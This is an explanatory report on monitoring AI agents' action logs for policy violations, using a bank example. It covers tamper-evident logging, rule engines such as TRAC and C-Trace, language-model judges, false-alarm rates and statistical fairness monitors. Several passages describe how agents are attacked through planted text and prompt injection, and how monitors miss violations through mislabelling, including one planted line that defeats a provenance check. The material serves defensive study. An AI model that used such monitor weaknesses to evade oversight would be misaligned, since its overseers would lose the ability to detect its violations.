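One partial remedy is to record actions at a point that the agent cannot avoid. In the design by Rhodes and Kang, the language model only proposes an action, a gateway allows or refuses it, and a separate component carries it out. Only that component holds the passwords needed to change anything outside, and the system must seal the record before the action takes effect. Even if a malicious message persuades the bank's agent to try to send an unlogged email, it cannot, because it has no access to the mail server. But the gateway records only what passes through it, so a marketing employee with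 a separate account at a mailing service could still send ads that never appear in the log.

The bank can find some of the actions missing from its log by comparing the log with records that someone else keeps. If the log contains 10,212 emails for March and the mail provider's delivery list contains 10,240, at least 28 emails are missing from the log. The true number could be higher, because log entries for emails that were never delivered would offset some of the missing ones. The bank should therefore match individual message numbers instead of comparing totals, and request a list from every provider it pays. It can match payments with account statements in the same way.

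Reconciliation works only for events that are also recorded outside the log. If the agent reveals another customer's balance in a chat and the log omits that reply, the only other record may be a screenshot on the customer's phone. The comparison also can't reveal a missing event if the same faulty software produced both lists, because the event will be missing from both.

Some processors support hardware attestation, which means they can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which code they loaded there. If that statement covers the model's weights, the bank no longer has to take the developer's word for the fingerprint in the approved-version rule, although it now has to trust the chip maker. Attestation does not prove that every customer's request went to the protected area. Attested code can also still take a sequence of actions that nobody authorised, as Rhodes and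 Kang note.

### Full records and data protection

The fields that reveal violations also make the log a detailed file on every customer, including their debts, complaints and private messages. Data-protection law generally limits how much personal data an organisation may collect and how long it may keep that data. ISO/IEC's draft allows organisations to restrict what they log for this reason but requires them to explain and justify the restriction. The bank can keep fewer records, remove details from them or delete them sooner, and each choice hides different violations.

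**Sampling.** If the bank keeps a random 10% of customers' records, it has a 10% chance of keeping the evidence of any single violation. If n customers each suffer one violation, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for 10 customers and 99% for 44. Sampling therefore suits frequent violations better than rare, serious ones.

The bank must also sample by customer, keeping either all of a customer's events or none. Otherwise it may keep the record of a marketing email and discard the consent that came before it, which makes a lawful email look like a violation. Sampling also makes estimates of approval rates less precise. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a full log gives the exact gap in approval rates, while a 10% sample leaves about 100 per group. At approval rates near 45%, the estimated gap then has a standard error of about 7 percentage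 points, which is too large to enforce a 5-point limit.

**Redaction.** The bank can replace each customer's name with a code that stays the same for that customer. The monitor can still tell whether her consent came before her emails, so it can still check the consent rule. Removing applicants' sex limits monitoring much more, because nobody can then compare approval rates for men and women. If the bank removes the text of messages, only the labels that software gave them at the time remain, and a reviewer can't discover that an ad was mislabelled as a bank statement.

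According to VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, organisations should store logs long term only if they need them for regulatory or legal purposes. The retention period must fit the rule being checked. If complaints must be answered within 30 days, a log that deletes records after 30 days would lose a complaint at about the time the violation becomes certain. Consent records may be needed for much longer, because an email sent this year may rely on an opt-in from three years ago. Under CEN's draft, if a dangerous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

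Deletion must also leave the tamper evidence intact. In a Merkle tree, the bank can delete a record's text and keep its code, so the root still matches. But someone could guess a short text such as "refused", hash it, and compare the result with the code. To prevent this, the bank can add a long random number to each record before hashing it and delete that number along with the text.

A monitor that checks events as they happen needs less history. With progression, the bank could store only the remaining formula and the verdict for each customer, and delete the messages immediately. But if it later found a mistake in the rule, it could not recheck past messages. For example, if the bank added the clause on withdrawals to its consent formula a year late, it could apply the clause to new emails, but it would have no records for finding the customers who had already received ads after withdrawing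 consent.

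## Checking logged events against rules

Many monitors check a log in two stages. A labeller extracts the facts from each event, and a rule engine then works out what their order implies. Suppose the bank's agent sends a customer the message "Fix your mortgage rate before Friday". The labeller marks it as an ad. The rule engine computes the verdict from that label and the formula that remains from earlier events, without processing the text itself.

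The labeller can be ordinary code, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. Code is enough to detect an opt-in, because the bank's form produces a structured record. Deciding whether an email counts as marketing usually takes a classifier or a language model.

When a two-stage monitor gives a wrong verdict, the cause is more likely to be a wrong label, a missing record or a badly chosen formula than a fault in the rule engine. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed 483 recorded attacks on AI agents through three rule engines, and all three flagged the same 347. Kahani and colleagues wrote their policy in three rule languages and found no disagreements between the verdicts on hundreds of traces.

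Other systems share the design. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one rule language both to check stored logs and to enforce rules on a running agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, describes TemporalGuard, which turns conversation messages into propositions and checks them against rules about past events. The survey adds that this kind of logic cannot express arithmetic, so an engine that handles the consent rule can't check the approval-rate rule without a separate way to count.

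The main alternative, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", is to give a language model the whole log and the policy in plain English and have it list the violations. This method needs no formulas, and the model can at least try to check a rule such as "greet the customer warmly". But one model then has to both recognise the facts and track their order, perhaps over thousands of events. A reviewer also has no list of labels to check.

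### How TRAC reaches a verdict

TRAC, the system that Alamdari and colleagues built, repeats the same procedure at every step of a trace:

1. It takes the new input and the system's output.
2. It runs the labeller on the history so far, to find which propositions are true now.
3. It uses progression to update the remaining formula.
4. If the formula has changed, it adds the step to a list called the witness.
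5. It reports the verdict.

The witness shows a reviewer why the monitor reached its verdict. In the bank's six-step trace, the agent emailed a mortgage offer at step 4, before the customer opted in at step 5. Only step 4 changed the formula, so the reviewer can start with that email instead of all six events.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound, meaning that no continuation of the trace can overturn a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied". The proof assumes a perfect labeller, which assigns every relevant proposition and no wrong ones. No labeller for free text is perfect, so in practice the theorem guarantees only that the logic adds no errors to those the labeller makes.

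Labelling errors differ in how much harm they do. For the consent rule, there are four kinds:

| Labelling error | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| The labeller takes an ad for a bank statement | The monitor misses a violation if the customer has not consented |
| The labeller takes a bank statement for an ad | The monitor raises a false alarm if the customer has not consented |
| The labeller overlooks an opt-in | The customer's next ad, though lawful, raises a false alarm |
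| The labeller takes a casual "yes, fine" for consent | The verdict becomes "satisfied" for good, and the monitor misses every later violation for that customer |

The last error is the worst because the verdict is final, so the bank has good reason to count only the opt-in form as consent.

Alamdari and colleagues also built a version that restarts the formula after each final verdict, so that one wrong label does not end the monitoring and staff can count repeated violations. But restarting can also cause errors. On the bank's trace, this version would report the violation at step 4 and restart, then report "satisfied" when the customer opts in at step 5 and restart again. It would then report the lawful offer at step 6 as a violation, because the restarted formula has no record of her consent. The bank can prevent this by having its labeller mark "consent on record" as true at every step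 from the opt-in until the customer withdraws consent.

### TRAC compared with language-model judges

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on logs from three simulated environments. In the first, an agent plans truck deliveries of 20 packages under 27 rules, such as "deliver package 3 before package 2". In TextWorld, a text game, the agent cooks a meal and must examine each item right after taking it. In ScienceWorld, the agent measures temperatures and must look around whenever it enters a room. The agents were given the rules but sometimes violated them.

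The experiment compared four ways to find the violations:

- a language model judges the log from the rules alone;
- the judge also gets examples of compliance and violation;
- the judge gets the examples and a correct list of the propositions true at each step;
- TRAC checks the log, with a language model as its labeller.

Each method's score is its F1 averaged over 40 runs. F1 combines precision (the share of a method's reports that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it reports). TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model as its labeller, it beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges correct propositions did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that the judges had more trouble with the order of events than with recognising the events.

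The language models' labels were 98–99% accurate in ScienceWorld and 87–99% accurate in TextWorld, but only 77–79% accurate in the truck environment. Model size made almost no difference there. A small Qwen model reached 77%, and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78%.

The comparison favours TRAC because Alamdari and colleagues determined the correct answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge also lost points whenever it interpreted an English rule differently from the formula. Part of the gap between their scores may come from ambiguous rules.

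A set of controlled tests looked at the order of events alone. The researchers generated random traces with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", so that a model couldn't use its knowledge of the world to guess what came next. The simple rule required an event A and, at some later step, an event B:

◇(A ∧ ○◇B)

The complex rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

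| What the researchers varied | Result with the simple rule | Result with the complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models got worse from a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models got worse too, and smaller ones fell to chance |
| Number of rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, most clearly for smaller models | The strongest models got clearly worse too |
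| Number of objects described at each step | Smaller models got worse; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models got worse too |

Neither more precise wording nor adding the formula to the prompt reliably helped. The bank's consent rule is closer to the simple rule, but a customer's consent and the ad that relies on it may be thousands of events apart.

These results probably understate what a judge can do today. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since come out. The tested models also had no tools. A judge that can write and run a short program could check the order of events in code, though it would then be building its own rule engine.

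### Other problems with judges

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows how a judge can detect a problem without anyone finding out. The paper studies an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic check that decides whether a conversation passes reported none. In another batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems.

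The language model had flagged many of the faults. Across 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart. Its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use the scores, because its developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed tests. A bank that uses a language model as a judge should therefore give each policy its own category and make sure that reported violations reach someone who can act on them.

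Language-model judges can also report far too many violations. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a flight-booking agent against 20 policies. Code could check 16 of them, and a language model helped to judge the other four, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. The judge flagged 77% of the instances, while human labelers flagged only 20%. It found 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its reports were correct. *PROBE* then rescored the results with fixed rules.

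The wording of the policy can also change the verdict. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an agent had republished copyrighted text from a public-health website. A DeepSeek model judged the log safe all three times under the original policy, but unsafe under two rewordings with the same meaning. An organisation that edits its policy for clarity could therefore see its violation count change even though the system's behaviour has not.

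Judges remain useful for violations that nobody anticipated. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to identify in advance every proposition that needs a label, and TRAC can't report a problem that no formula covers. The bank could use a rule engine for the consent rule and have a judge read a sample of conversations for anything else that looks wrong.

### C-Trace and data-protection rules

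Kahani and colleagues apply the two-stage design to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Their monitor, C-Trace, assigns each event one of six types: user message, assistant message, tool call, tool response, consent or erasure request. Its labeller, which they call an extractor, adds the categories of personal data in the event, such as an email address or a date of birth. C-Trace also records the purposes of the event, such as support or marketing, which it takes mainly from a list that assigns a purpose to each tool. It then checks four rules:

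| Principle | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Using data for a purpose requires earlier consent for that purpose, unless the policy exempts it as a legitimate interest | The agent sends an ad to a customer who merely claims to have agreed |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must be on the declared list | The agent exports an address to an undeclared analytics service |
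| Data minimisation | A tool call may carry only data that at least one of its purposes needs | A refund request includes a government ID number |
| Right to erasure | After an erasure request, no event may disclose that person's data | The agent reads the customer's old address back to her |

The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline agent, a medical assistant and an agent that checks the identity of new bank customers. All four ran on the small model GPT-4o mini, which they set up not to refuse requests so that the results would show what the monitor achieved alone. They tested each agent with 400 attack dialogues, a kind of probe, using 100 for each rule. A language model generated half of the dialogues, and the other half began with published prompts designed to make models misbehave.

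For comparison, they also ran two stateless filters, which judge each event without regard to earlier ones. One blocks any tool call that contains certain sensitive categories of data. The other, Microsoft's Presidio, detects personal data such as passport numbers in text. For the bank agent, the results were as follows:

| | No monitor | Category filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
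| Consent violations let through, per 100 dialogues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Purpose violations let through | 58 | 23 | 57 | 0 |
| Data-minimisation violations let through | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure violations let through | 48 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Ordinary dialogues with a wrongly blocked event | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

Both filters stopped the agent from collecting too much data, but the category filter also blocked nearly every legitimate customer, because a bank has to collect identity details. Neither filter stopped any of the consent violations. A marketing email may contain no sensitive data and still be unlawful because it was sent without prior consent.

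C-Trace's zeros follow from the test's design. The program that decided whether an attack had succeeded used the same events and policy as the monitor, so with exact labels the monitor was bound to catch every violation the program could count. As a separate check, the researchers gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. It agreed in 88% of cases overall and in every erasure case, but in only 71% of consent cases, where it was less clear whether the law required consent.

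### What happens when labels are wrong

The informative result comes from a test with imperfect labels. Kahani and colleagues randomly removed a share of the data-category labels from the monitor's input, while the program that counted violations kept the full set. In a separate test they added false labels to ordinary dialogues and counted the false alarms. The table gives the worst result for any agent and rule:

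| Share of labels removed or added | Violations let through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | up to 12% | up to 16% |
| 25% | up to 33% | up to 24% |
| 50% | up to 60% | up to 54% |

The monitor let through 10%, 25% and 53% of violations of the bank agent's consent rule, almost exactly the share of labels that the researchers had removed. The rule engine cannot make up for a missing label. The monitor still let through no violations of purpose limitation, but only because the test did not alter the purpose labels.

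Real labellers rarely fail at random. If the bank's labeller is right about 90% of emails overall but never recognises an ad written in Turkish, the bank will miss every such violation against its Turkish-speaking customers. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not reproduce failures of this kind. Kekatos and colleagues found a systematic error in their own labeller, which searched for the letters "ack" as a sign of approval and so also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. After they corrected this and a related mistake, the share of successful attacks they detected on one benchmark rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

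An attacker can also cause labelling errors on purpose. Kekatos and colleagues tried rules that depend on where an agent got a piece of data, such as the payee of a transfer. One line of planted text defeated a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying each piece of data to the specific look-up that produced it, which didn't reduce detection or add false alarms.

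### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good labeller produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of the bank's 100,000 conversations in a month contain a violation. A labeller with 90% recall flags 9 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also wrongly flags about 1,000 conversations that contain no violation.

- Of the 10 conversations with a violation, it flags 9.
- Of the 99,990 others, it flags 1%, or about 1,000.
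- The bank gets about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real.

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general, if π is the share of conversations with a violation, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Better recall would hardly change this, because there is only one more violation to find. A lower false-alarm rate changes it a great deal:

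| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The bank should also check whether a stated false-alarm rate applies to events or to conversations. If the labeller wrongly flags 1% of events, each conversation has 20 events, and the errors are independent, then about 18% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰) will raise an alarm, or roughly 18,000 a month.

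Precision measured in a test can be misleading for the same reason. The judge in Mishra and colleagues' study had a precision of 24% in a test where a fifth of the instances were violations. Those figures imply that it flagged nearly three quarters of the harmless instances. With the same error rates on the bank's conversations, it would raise more than 70,000 false alarms while finding the same nine violations.

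A single accuracy figure isn't enough either. If 1% of emails are ads, a labeller that never reports an ad is 99% accurate. The bank needs to know both the recall and the false-alarm rate for each proposition, measured on its own customers' messages.

### What a second review costs

The usual response is to have people check the alarms. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this arrangement at leading AI companies, where models flag suspicious transcripts of the companies' own agents and human reviewers examine the flagged activity. If a reviewer at the bank needs five minutes per alarm, 1,009 alarms take 84 hours, or more than nine hours for each violation found. The reviewer also has to read the private conversations of about 1,000 customers whose cases involved no violation.

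A language model could screen the alarms before a person reviews them. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 58 alarms remain, 8 of them real, and the reviewer needs about five hours. The bank then finds 8 of the 10 violations, one fewer than without the model.

This calculation assumes that the second model is no more likely to fail on the conversations the first one got wrong than on any others. A model from the same developer may well repeat the first one's mistakes. Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging the scores of models from several providers consistently worked better than running one model several times, and that models from the same family often gave very similar judgements. Two cheap models together often did better than a single run of an expensive one.

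Reviewing alarms cannot uncover the violation that the labeller missed. The bank could read a random sample of the conversations that raised no alarm, but a sample of 1,000 out of roughly 99,000 has a 1% chance of including the missed violation. It takes less work to estimate recall by planting known violations in a copy of the log and counting how many the monitor reports. The estimate will be too high if the planted violations are easier to detect than real ones.

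### Blocking and other interventions

Blocking an action before it takes effect matters for emails, because a reviewer who reads the alarm the next morning can't take back an ad that has already been sent. C-Trace's rule checks added a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, which causes no noticeable delay. Labelling events with a language model would take far longer.

False alarms do more harm when the monitor blocks actions. With the labeller from the example, the bank would interfere with about 1,000 legitimate conversations to prevent nine violations. That may be acceptable if the result is a delayed ad, but not if a customer's rent payment fails.

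Rules that catch most attacks can also flag many harmless runs when the log lacks the facts needed to check them. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules, such as "no payment without earlier approval", to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tests, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. The logs contained no approvals, so every payment counted as unapproved. The researchers consider rules with this many false alarms suitable for choosing cases for human review, but not for blocking.

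Blocking also requires the alarm to come in time. The rules raised an alarm before the final harmful action in 52.4% of the successful attacks, only at that action in 17.7%, and not at all in 29.9%.

There are milder options than blocking. C-Trace can remove unnecessary data from a tool call and then check the call again, so the customer can still get her refund. The bank could also hold a doubtful ad until an employee reviews it, and let account statements go out immediately. Kahani and colleagues suggest blocking by default when the labeller is unsure about high-risk data. This causes more false alarms but fewer missed violations.

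Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC to act before a violation occurs. The agent's model generates several possible continuations, and TRAC uses them to estimate how likely a violation is within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, TRAC intervenes by generating five alternative outputs and choosing the one with the fewest predicted violations, adding the rule at risk to the agent's prompt, or handing the next step to a model instructed only to follow the rules.

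In 40 runs per environment, the interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. No method worked best everywhere, but at least one helped for every combination of model and environment. The soundness theorem doesn't cover these predictions, which are estimates from a few samples, and generating the samples adds computation to each step the agent takes.

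## Finding unequal treatment in logs

To check the approval-rate rule, a monitor has to count decisions. For each group it stores the number of applicants so far and the share the bank approved. If xₜ is 1 when the bank approves applicant t and 0 when it refuses, the rate changes with each decision as follows:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − Rₜ₋₁) / t

If the bank has approved 60 of 100 applicants and approves the next one too, the rate rises from 60% to 60.4%.

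Such a rate proves different things depending on how the bank words its rule. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use coin tosses to distinguish the observed share of heads from the coin's bias, which nobody can observe directly. If the rule covers last quarter's decisions, arithmetic on a complete log is enough, and rates of 60% and 54% violate the 5-point limit. But if the bank wants to know whether its scoring model tends to favour one group and will go on doing so, last quarter's decisions are only a sample, and part of the gap may be due to chance.

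### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

The approval-rate rule limits a quantity that researchers call demographic parity. For groups A and B it is

P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)

where P(approved | A) is the probability that the bank approves an applicant from group A. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among applicants who would repay:

P(approved | A, would repay) − P(approved | B, would repay)

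The two measures can give different results. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 700 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. The bank approves 600 people in group A, including 560 who would repay, and 540 in group B, including 480 who would repay. The approval rates are 60% and 54%, which violates the approval-rate rule, but the bank approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group, so its equal-opportunity gap is zero.

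### How the interval narrows

To allow for luck, a monitor reports an interval along with its estimate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of cases. With n applicants in each group and observed rates a and b, the interval for the gap is approximately

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n )

For observed rates of 60% and 54%, this gives:

| Applicants per group | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Verdict on the 5-point limit |
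|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 to 10.3 | undecided |
| 10,000 | 4.6 to 7.4 | undecided |
| 50,000 | 5.4 to 6.6 | violated |

The estimate is 6 points in every row, but only the last interval lies entirely above the 5-point limit. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it requires four times as many applicants. At these rates, the lower end of the interval rises above the limit at about 18,800 applicants per group. This verdict can be wrong even when every label is right, unlike a verdict from a temporal formula.

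Some tools leave out the interval. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor in which an engineer can write demographic parity as a one-line trigger that raises an alarm as soon as the difference between the observed rates exceeds the limit. If the true gap were 4 points, the observed gap would still have about a one-in-three chance of exceeding a 5-point limit after 1,000 applicants per group.

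The trigger is more useful for drawing attention to a pattern. Baumeister and colleagues applied the tool to the Google Play Store's content-moderation decisions for December 2025, taken from a public EU database. Software alone handled over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suspect a shortage of fluent moderators, but they can't confirm this from the decision records.

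### Why daily checks produce false findings

The 95% guarantee covers one check, at a sample size that the bank chose in advance. If the bank recalculates the interval every day and acts the first time it lies above 5 points, random variation is more likely to mislead it. With ten equally spaced checks, the probability that at least one interval misses the true gap rises from 5% to about 19%, and with twenty checks to about 25%. It rises more slowly than it would for ten or twenty separate samples, because each check reuses the earlier data. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) notes that statisticians call this practice "peeking". *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on risk decisions whose results arrive late, raises the same objection to using ordinary intervals in continuous monitoring.

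Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, call a monitor "pointwise sound" if its interval has, say, a 95% probability of containing the true value at any single moment. A "uniformly sound" monitor has a 95% probability of being right at all moments, including future ones. They use a fair coin to prove that the difference matters, scoring +1 for heads and −1 for tails so the true average is 0. They put a standard margin around the observed average that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of tosses. At any given toss, the interval contains 0 with the promised probability. But the largest swings of the average shrink slightly more slowly than the margin, so if the tosses continue forever, the interval is certain to exclude 0 at some point.

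A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, with the guarantee

P(the true value lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the error the bank will accept, such as 5%. The bank can look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper about testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives a simple construction. It divides δ among all future checks and allots the share 6δ/(π²n²) to check n. With δ at 5%, the first check gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. The shares add up to δ however long the monitoring continues.

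Each later check thus has to meet a stricter standard, which makes its interval wider. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the cost with a technique called stitching, which allots the error to ever longer stretches of time instead of single checks. For one approval rate after t decisions, Cano and colleagues give these margins, with natural logarithms:

- Pointwise: √( log(2/δ) / (2t) )
- Uniform: √( 1.1 × (2 log(π log(t)/√6) + log(2/δ)) / t )

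The next table applies both formulas to the bank's observed gap of 6 points. It splits the 5% error equally between the two groups and adds their margins.

| Applicants per group | Pointwise interval, in points | Uniform interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3.4 to 15.4 | −13.6 to 25.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 to 9.0 | −0.4 to 12.4 |
| 50,000 | 4.7 to 7.3 | 3.1 to 8.9 |

The uniform margins are a little more than twice as wide as the pointwise ones, and even 50,000 applicants per group are no longer enough to prove a violation, which would take about 440,000. The margins in both columns are wider than the ordinary interval's because the formulas hold for any true rate and any sample size, and because adding two margins loses some precision.

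Much of that width is avoidable. Chugg and colleagues replace the interval with a bet. Imagine a sceptic who starts with €1 and thinks the bank favours group A. She takes the decisions in pairs, one from each group, and before each pair she stakes a fraction λ of her money. Her money is then multiplied by

1 + λ(decision for A − decision for B)

with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. If the two groups have the same approval rate, she can't expect to gain, and the chance that she ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. If she does reach it, the bank can reject equal treatment at the 5% level, whatever day it is. At true rates of 60% and 54%, with the best constant stake of about 12%, she would typically get there after about 800 pairs.

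That shows only that the rates differ, but Chugg and colleagues extend the method to rules that tolerate a small gap. If the sceptic bets that the gap is more than 5 points, she typically needs about 29,000 pairs with the best stake. In practice she needs more, because she has to learn the stake as she goes. This is still far below 440,000. A bank that checks every day would therefore do better with a test built for its own rule than with a general formula.

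### What the fairness monitors assume

The formulas so far assume that decisions are independent, with the same probabilities each time. Henzinger and colleagues relax this assumption by modelling the bank as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities depending only on its current state. In the simplest version, an applicant from group A or B arrives, the bank grants or refuses the loan, and the next applicant arrives. The monitor is not given the probabilities. It must observe every state, and the chain must keep returning to each one.

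Each visit to a state then counts as a new coin toss. Suppose a chain passes through states 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the monitor wants the probability that state 2 follows state 1. The chain leaves state 1 three times. The monitor records a 1 when state 2 follows and a 0 when it doesn't, which gives 1, 0, 1 and an estimate of two thirds. To estimate the gap between two groups, the monitor subtracts one group's record from the other's item by item and calculates one interval for the average difference. This interval is narrower than the one an earlier method produced by calculating an interval for each group and combining them.

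The researchers tested this on simulated lending and college admissions. An update took 13.0 to 53.8 microseconds on a 2017 laptop, and the monitors stored only 15 to 46 numbers. Averaged over 10 runs, the intervals were centred on the true values. But the simulated systems were Markov chains, so the tests did not cover real systems that violate that assumption, such as a bank that approves fewer loans towards the end of a month as its lending budget runs out. The experiments also used only pointwise monitors.

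#### When the monitor sees only part of the system

An outside monitor may have access to each applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score. This hidden information can make successive decisions depend on each other. Cano and colleagues give the example of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time. If someone tosses one coin for a long stretch before switching to the other, heads and tails balance out in the long run. A monitor designed for a single coin would nevertheless report a bias with high confidence long before the switch.

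*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) deals with this by adding three assumptions. The system must have settled into its long-run pattern before monitoring starts, and it must not run in a fixed cycle. The monitor must also be given an upper limit on the system's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the current one. The margin grows with the square root of that limit.

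Narrowing the margin of error enough to be useful can take an impractical number of observations. In the 2025 paper, Henzinger and colleagues monitored a simulated lender with 171 hidden states, using a cautious limit of about 170,590 steps. After some 700 million steps the estimate had nearly converged, but the interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. They calculated that reducing the margin for demographic parity to 10 points would take about a trillion observations, or about 2,700 years at a million observations a day. In a small artificial example they could calculate a much better limit, 7.45 steps instead of 204.94, which makes the margin for a single rate about five times narrower. An outsider who knows little about a bank's internal workings has no obvious way to find such a limit.

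#### When the system changes

A fixed probability also poorly describes a model that the bank keeps updating. Suppose a log holds 50,000 decisions per group with no gap, and a new version then produces a gap of 8 points. After 5,000 more decisions per group, the gap in the whole log is only 0.7 points. If the log records the model version, the bank can restart the count with each new version. It can also count only recent decisions, as FairMon allows, but the size of the window then limits how narrow the interval can get.

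The bank's own decisions can change its applicants too. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) monitor the gap between two groups' average credit scores while lending changes those scores. In their example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 1 point and a default lowers it by 1, so the average in a group of N people moves by 1/N. The monitor must be given this "change function", but it estimates the starting average from the scores it observes. If loans have raised a group's average by 0.2 points since January, the monitor subtracts 0.2 from today's observed score, averages the corrected scores to estimate the January average, and adds 0.2 to estimate today's.

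In simulations the intervals matched the true gap throughout, and each update took about 3 microseconds. The researchers compared a lender that only maximised its own reward with one that also aimed for equal opportunity in each round of decisions. The reward-maximising lender produced the fairer distribution of credit scores in the long run. A monitor that checked only approval decisions would have missed this. However, the guarantee is only pointwise, and a bank rarely knows its change function so exactly, since nobody can predict how far a recession will move each group's scores.

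### Comparing each applicant with earlier ones

The matched-applicant rule needs two applications to compare, and a large log may happen to contain two applicants who are nearly alike but got different decisions. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a tool called Clemont that looks for such pairs. It checks that, for any two inputs x and x′ in the log,

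if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then the decisions are the same

where d measures the distance between two inputs and ε is the radius within which they count as similar. (The general version also allows small differences between outputs.) After each decision, Clemont searches for every earlier input within the radius that had a different result and hands the list to a human reviewer.

Computer scientists call this task fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search. The simplest method compares the new applicant with everyone in the log, so the work grows with the number of past decisions times the number of features. Clemont can also index past inputs so that it can quickly rule out distant ones. Rebuilding the index after each decision would be slow, so the tool keeps recent inputs in a separate list, searches that list in full, and merges it into the index at intervals. Another method divides the space of inputs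 into boxes of width ε and searches only the new applicant's box and the adjacent boxes.

A group-rate monitor can discard each decision after counting it, but Clemont has to keep them all. On three standard data sets about people, with 1,000 to 48,800 records each, this needed at most 360 megabytes, and the two index-based methods took between 0.3 and 5.4 milliseconds per decision. On images with about 150,000 features, one index-based search took 37.73 seconds per image on a single processor thread and 0.62 seconds on 16 threads, with at least 65 gigabytes of memory. A loan application has few features, so a bank's main obstacle would be the law on keeping personal data. If the bank deletes applications after a year, Clemont can't compare new applicants with those from more than a year ago.

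Across those three data sets, the share of inputs that conflicted with an earlier one ranged from 0% to 55.4% for models without special fairness training. Fairness training generally reduced the share, but not always to zero. These figures don't measure discrimination directly. If a model approves only applicants with incomes of €40,000 or more, it accepts someone at €40,000 and refuses someone at €39,999, and Clemont flags the pair even if both are women. The share also tends to rise as the log grows, because each new input has more earlier inputs it could resemble.

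To use the tool for the matched-applicant rule, the bank should leave sex out of the distance and check whether the conflicts favor one sex. Suppose Clemont finds 200 pairs of a man and a woman with similar files and different decisions. If the man got the loan in about 100 of them, the cut-off may explain the conflicts. If he got it in 160, sex or something closely linked to it probably affects the decision.

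The result depends heavily on how the bank defines similarity. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.03 in income, 0.02 in debt and 0.04 in age, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If distance means the largest single difference, they are 0.04 apart, and a radius of 0.05 makes them similar. If it means straight-line distance, they are 0.054 apart, and the monitor ignores them. The bank also has to decide, since no algorithm can, whether a ten-year difference in age matters as much as a €10,000 difference in income.

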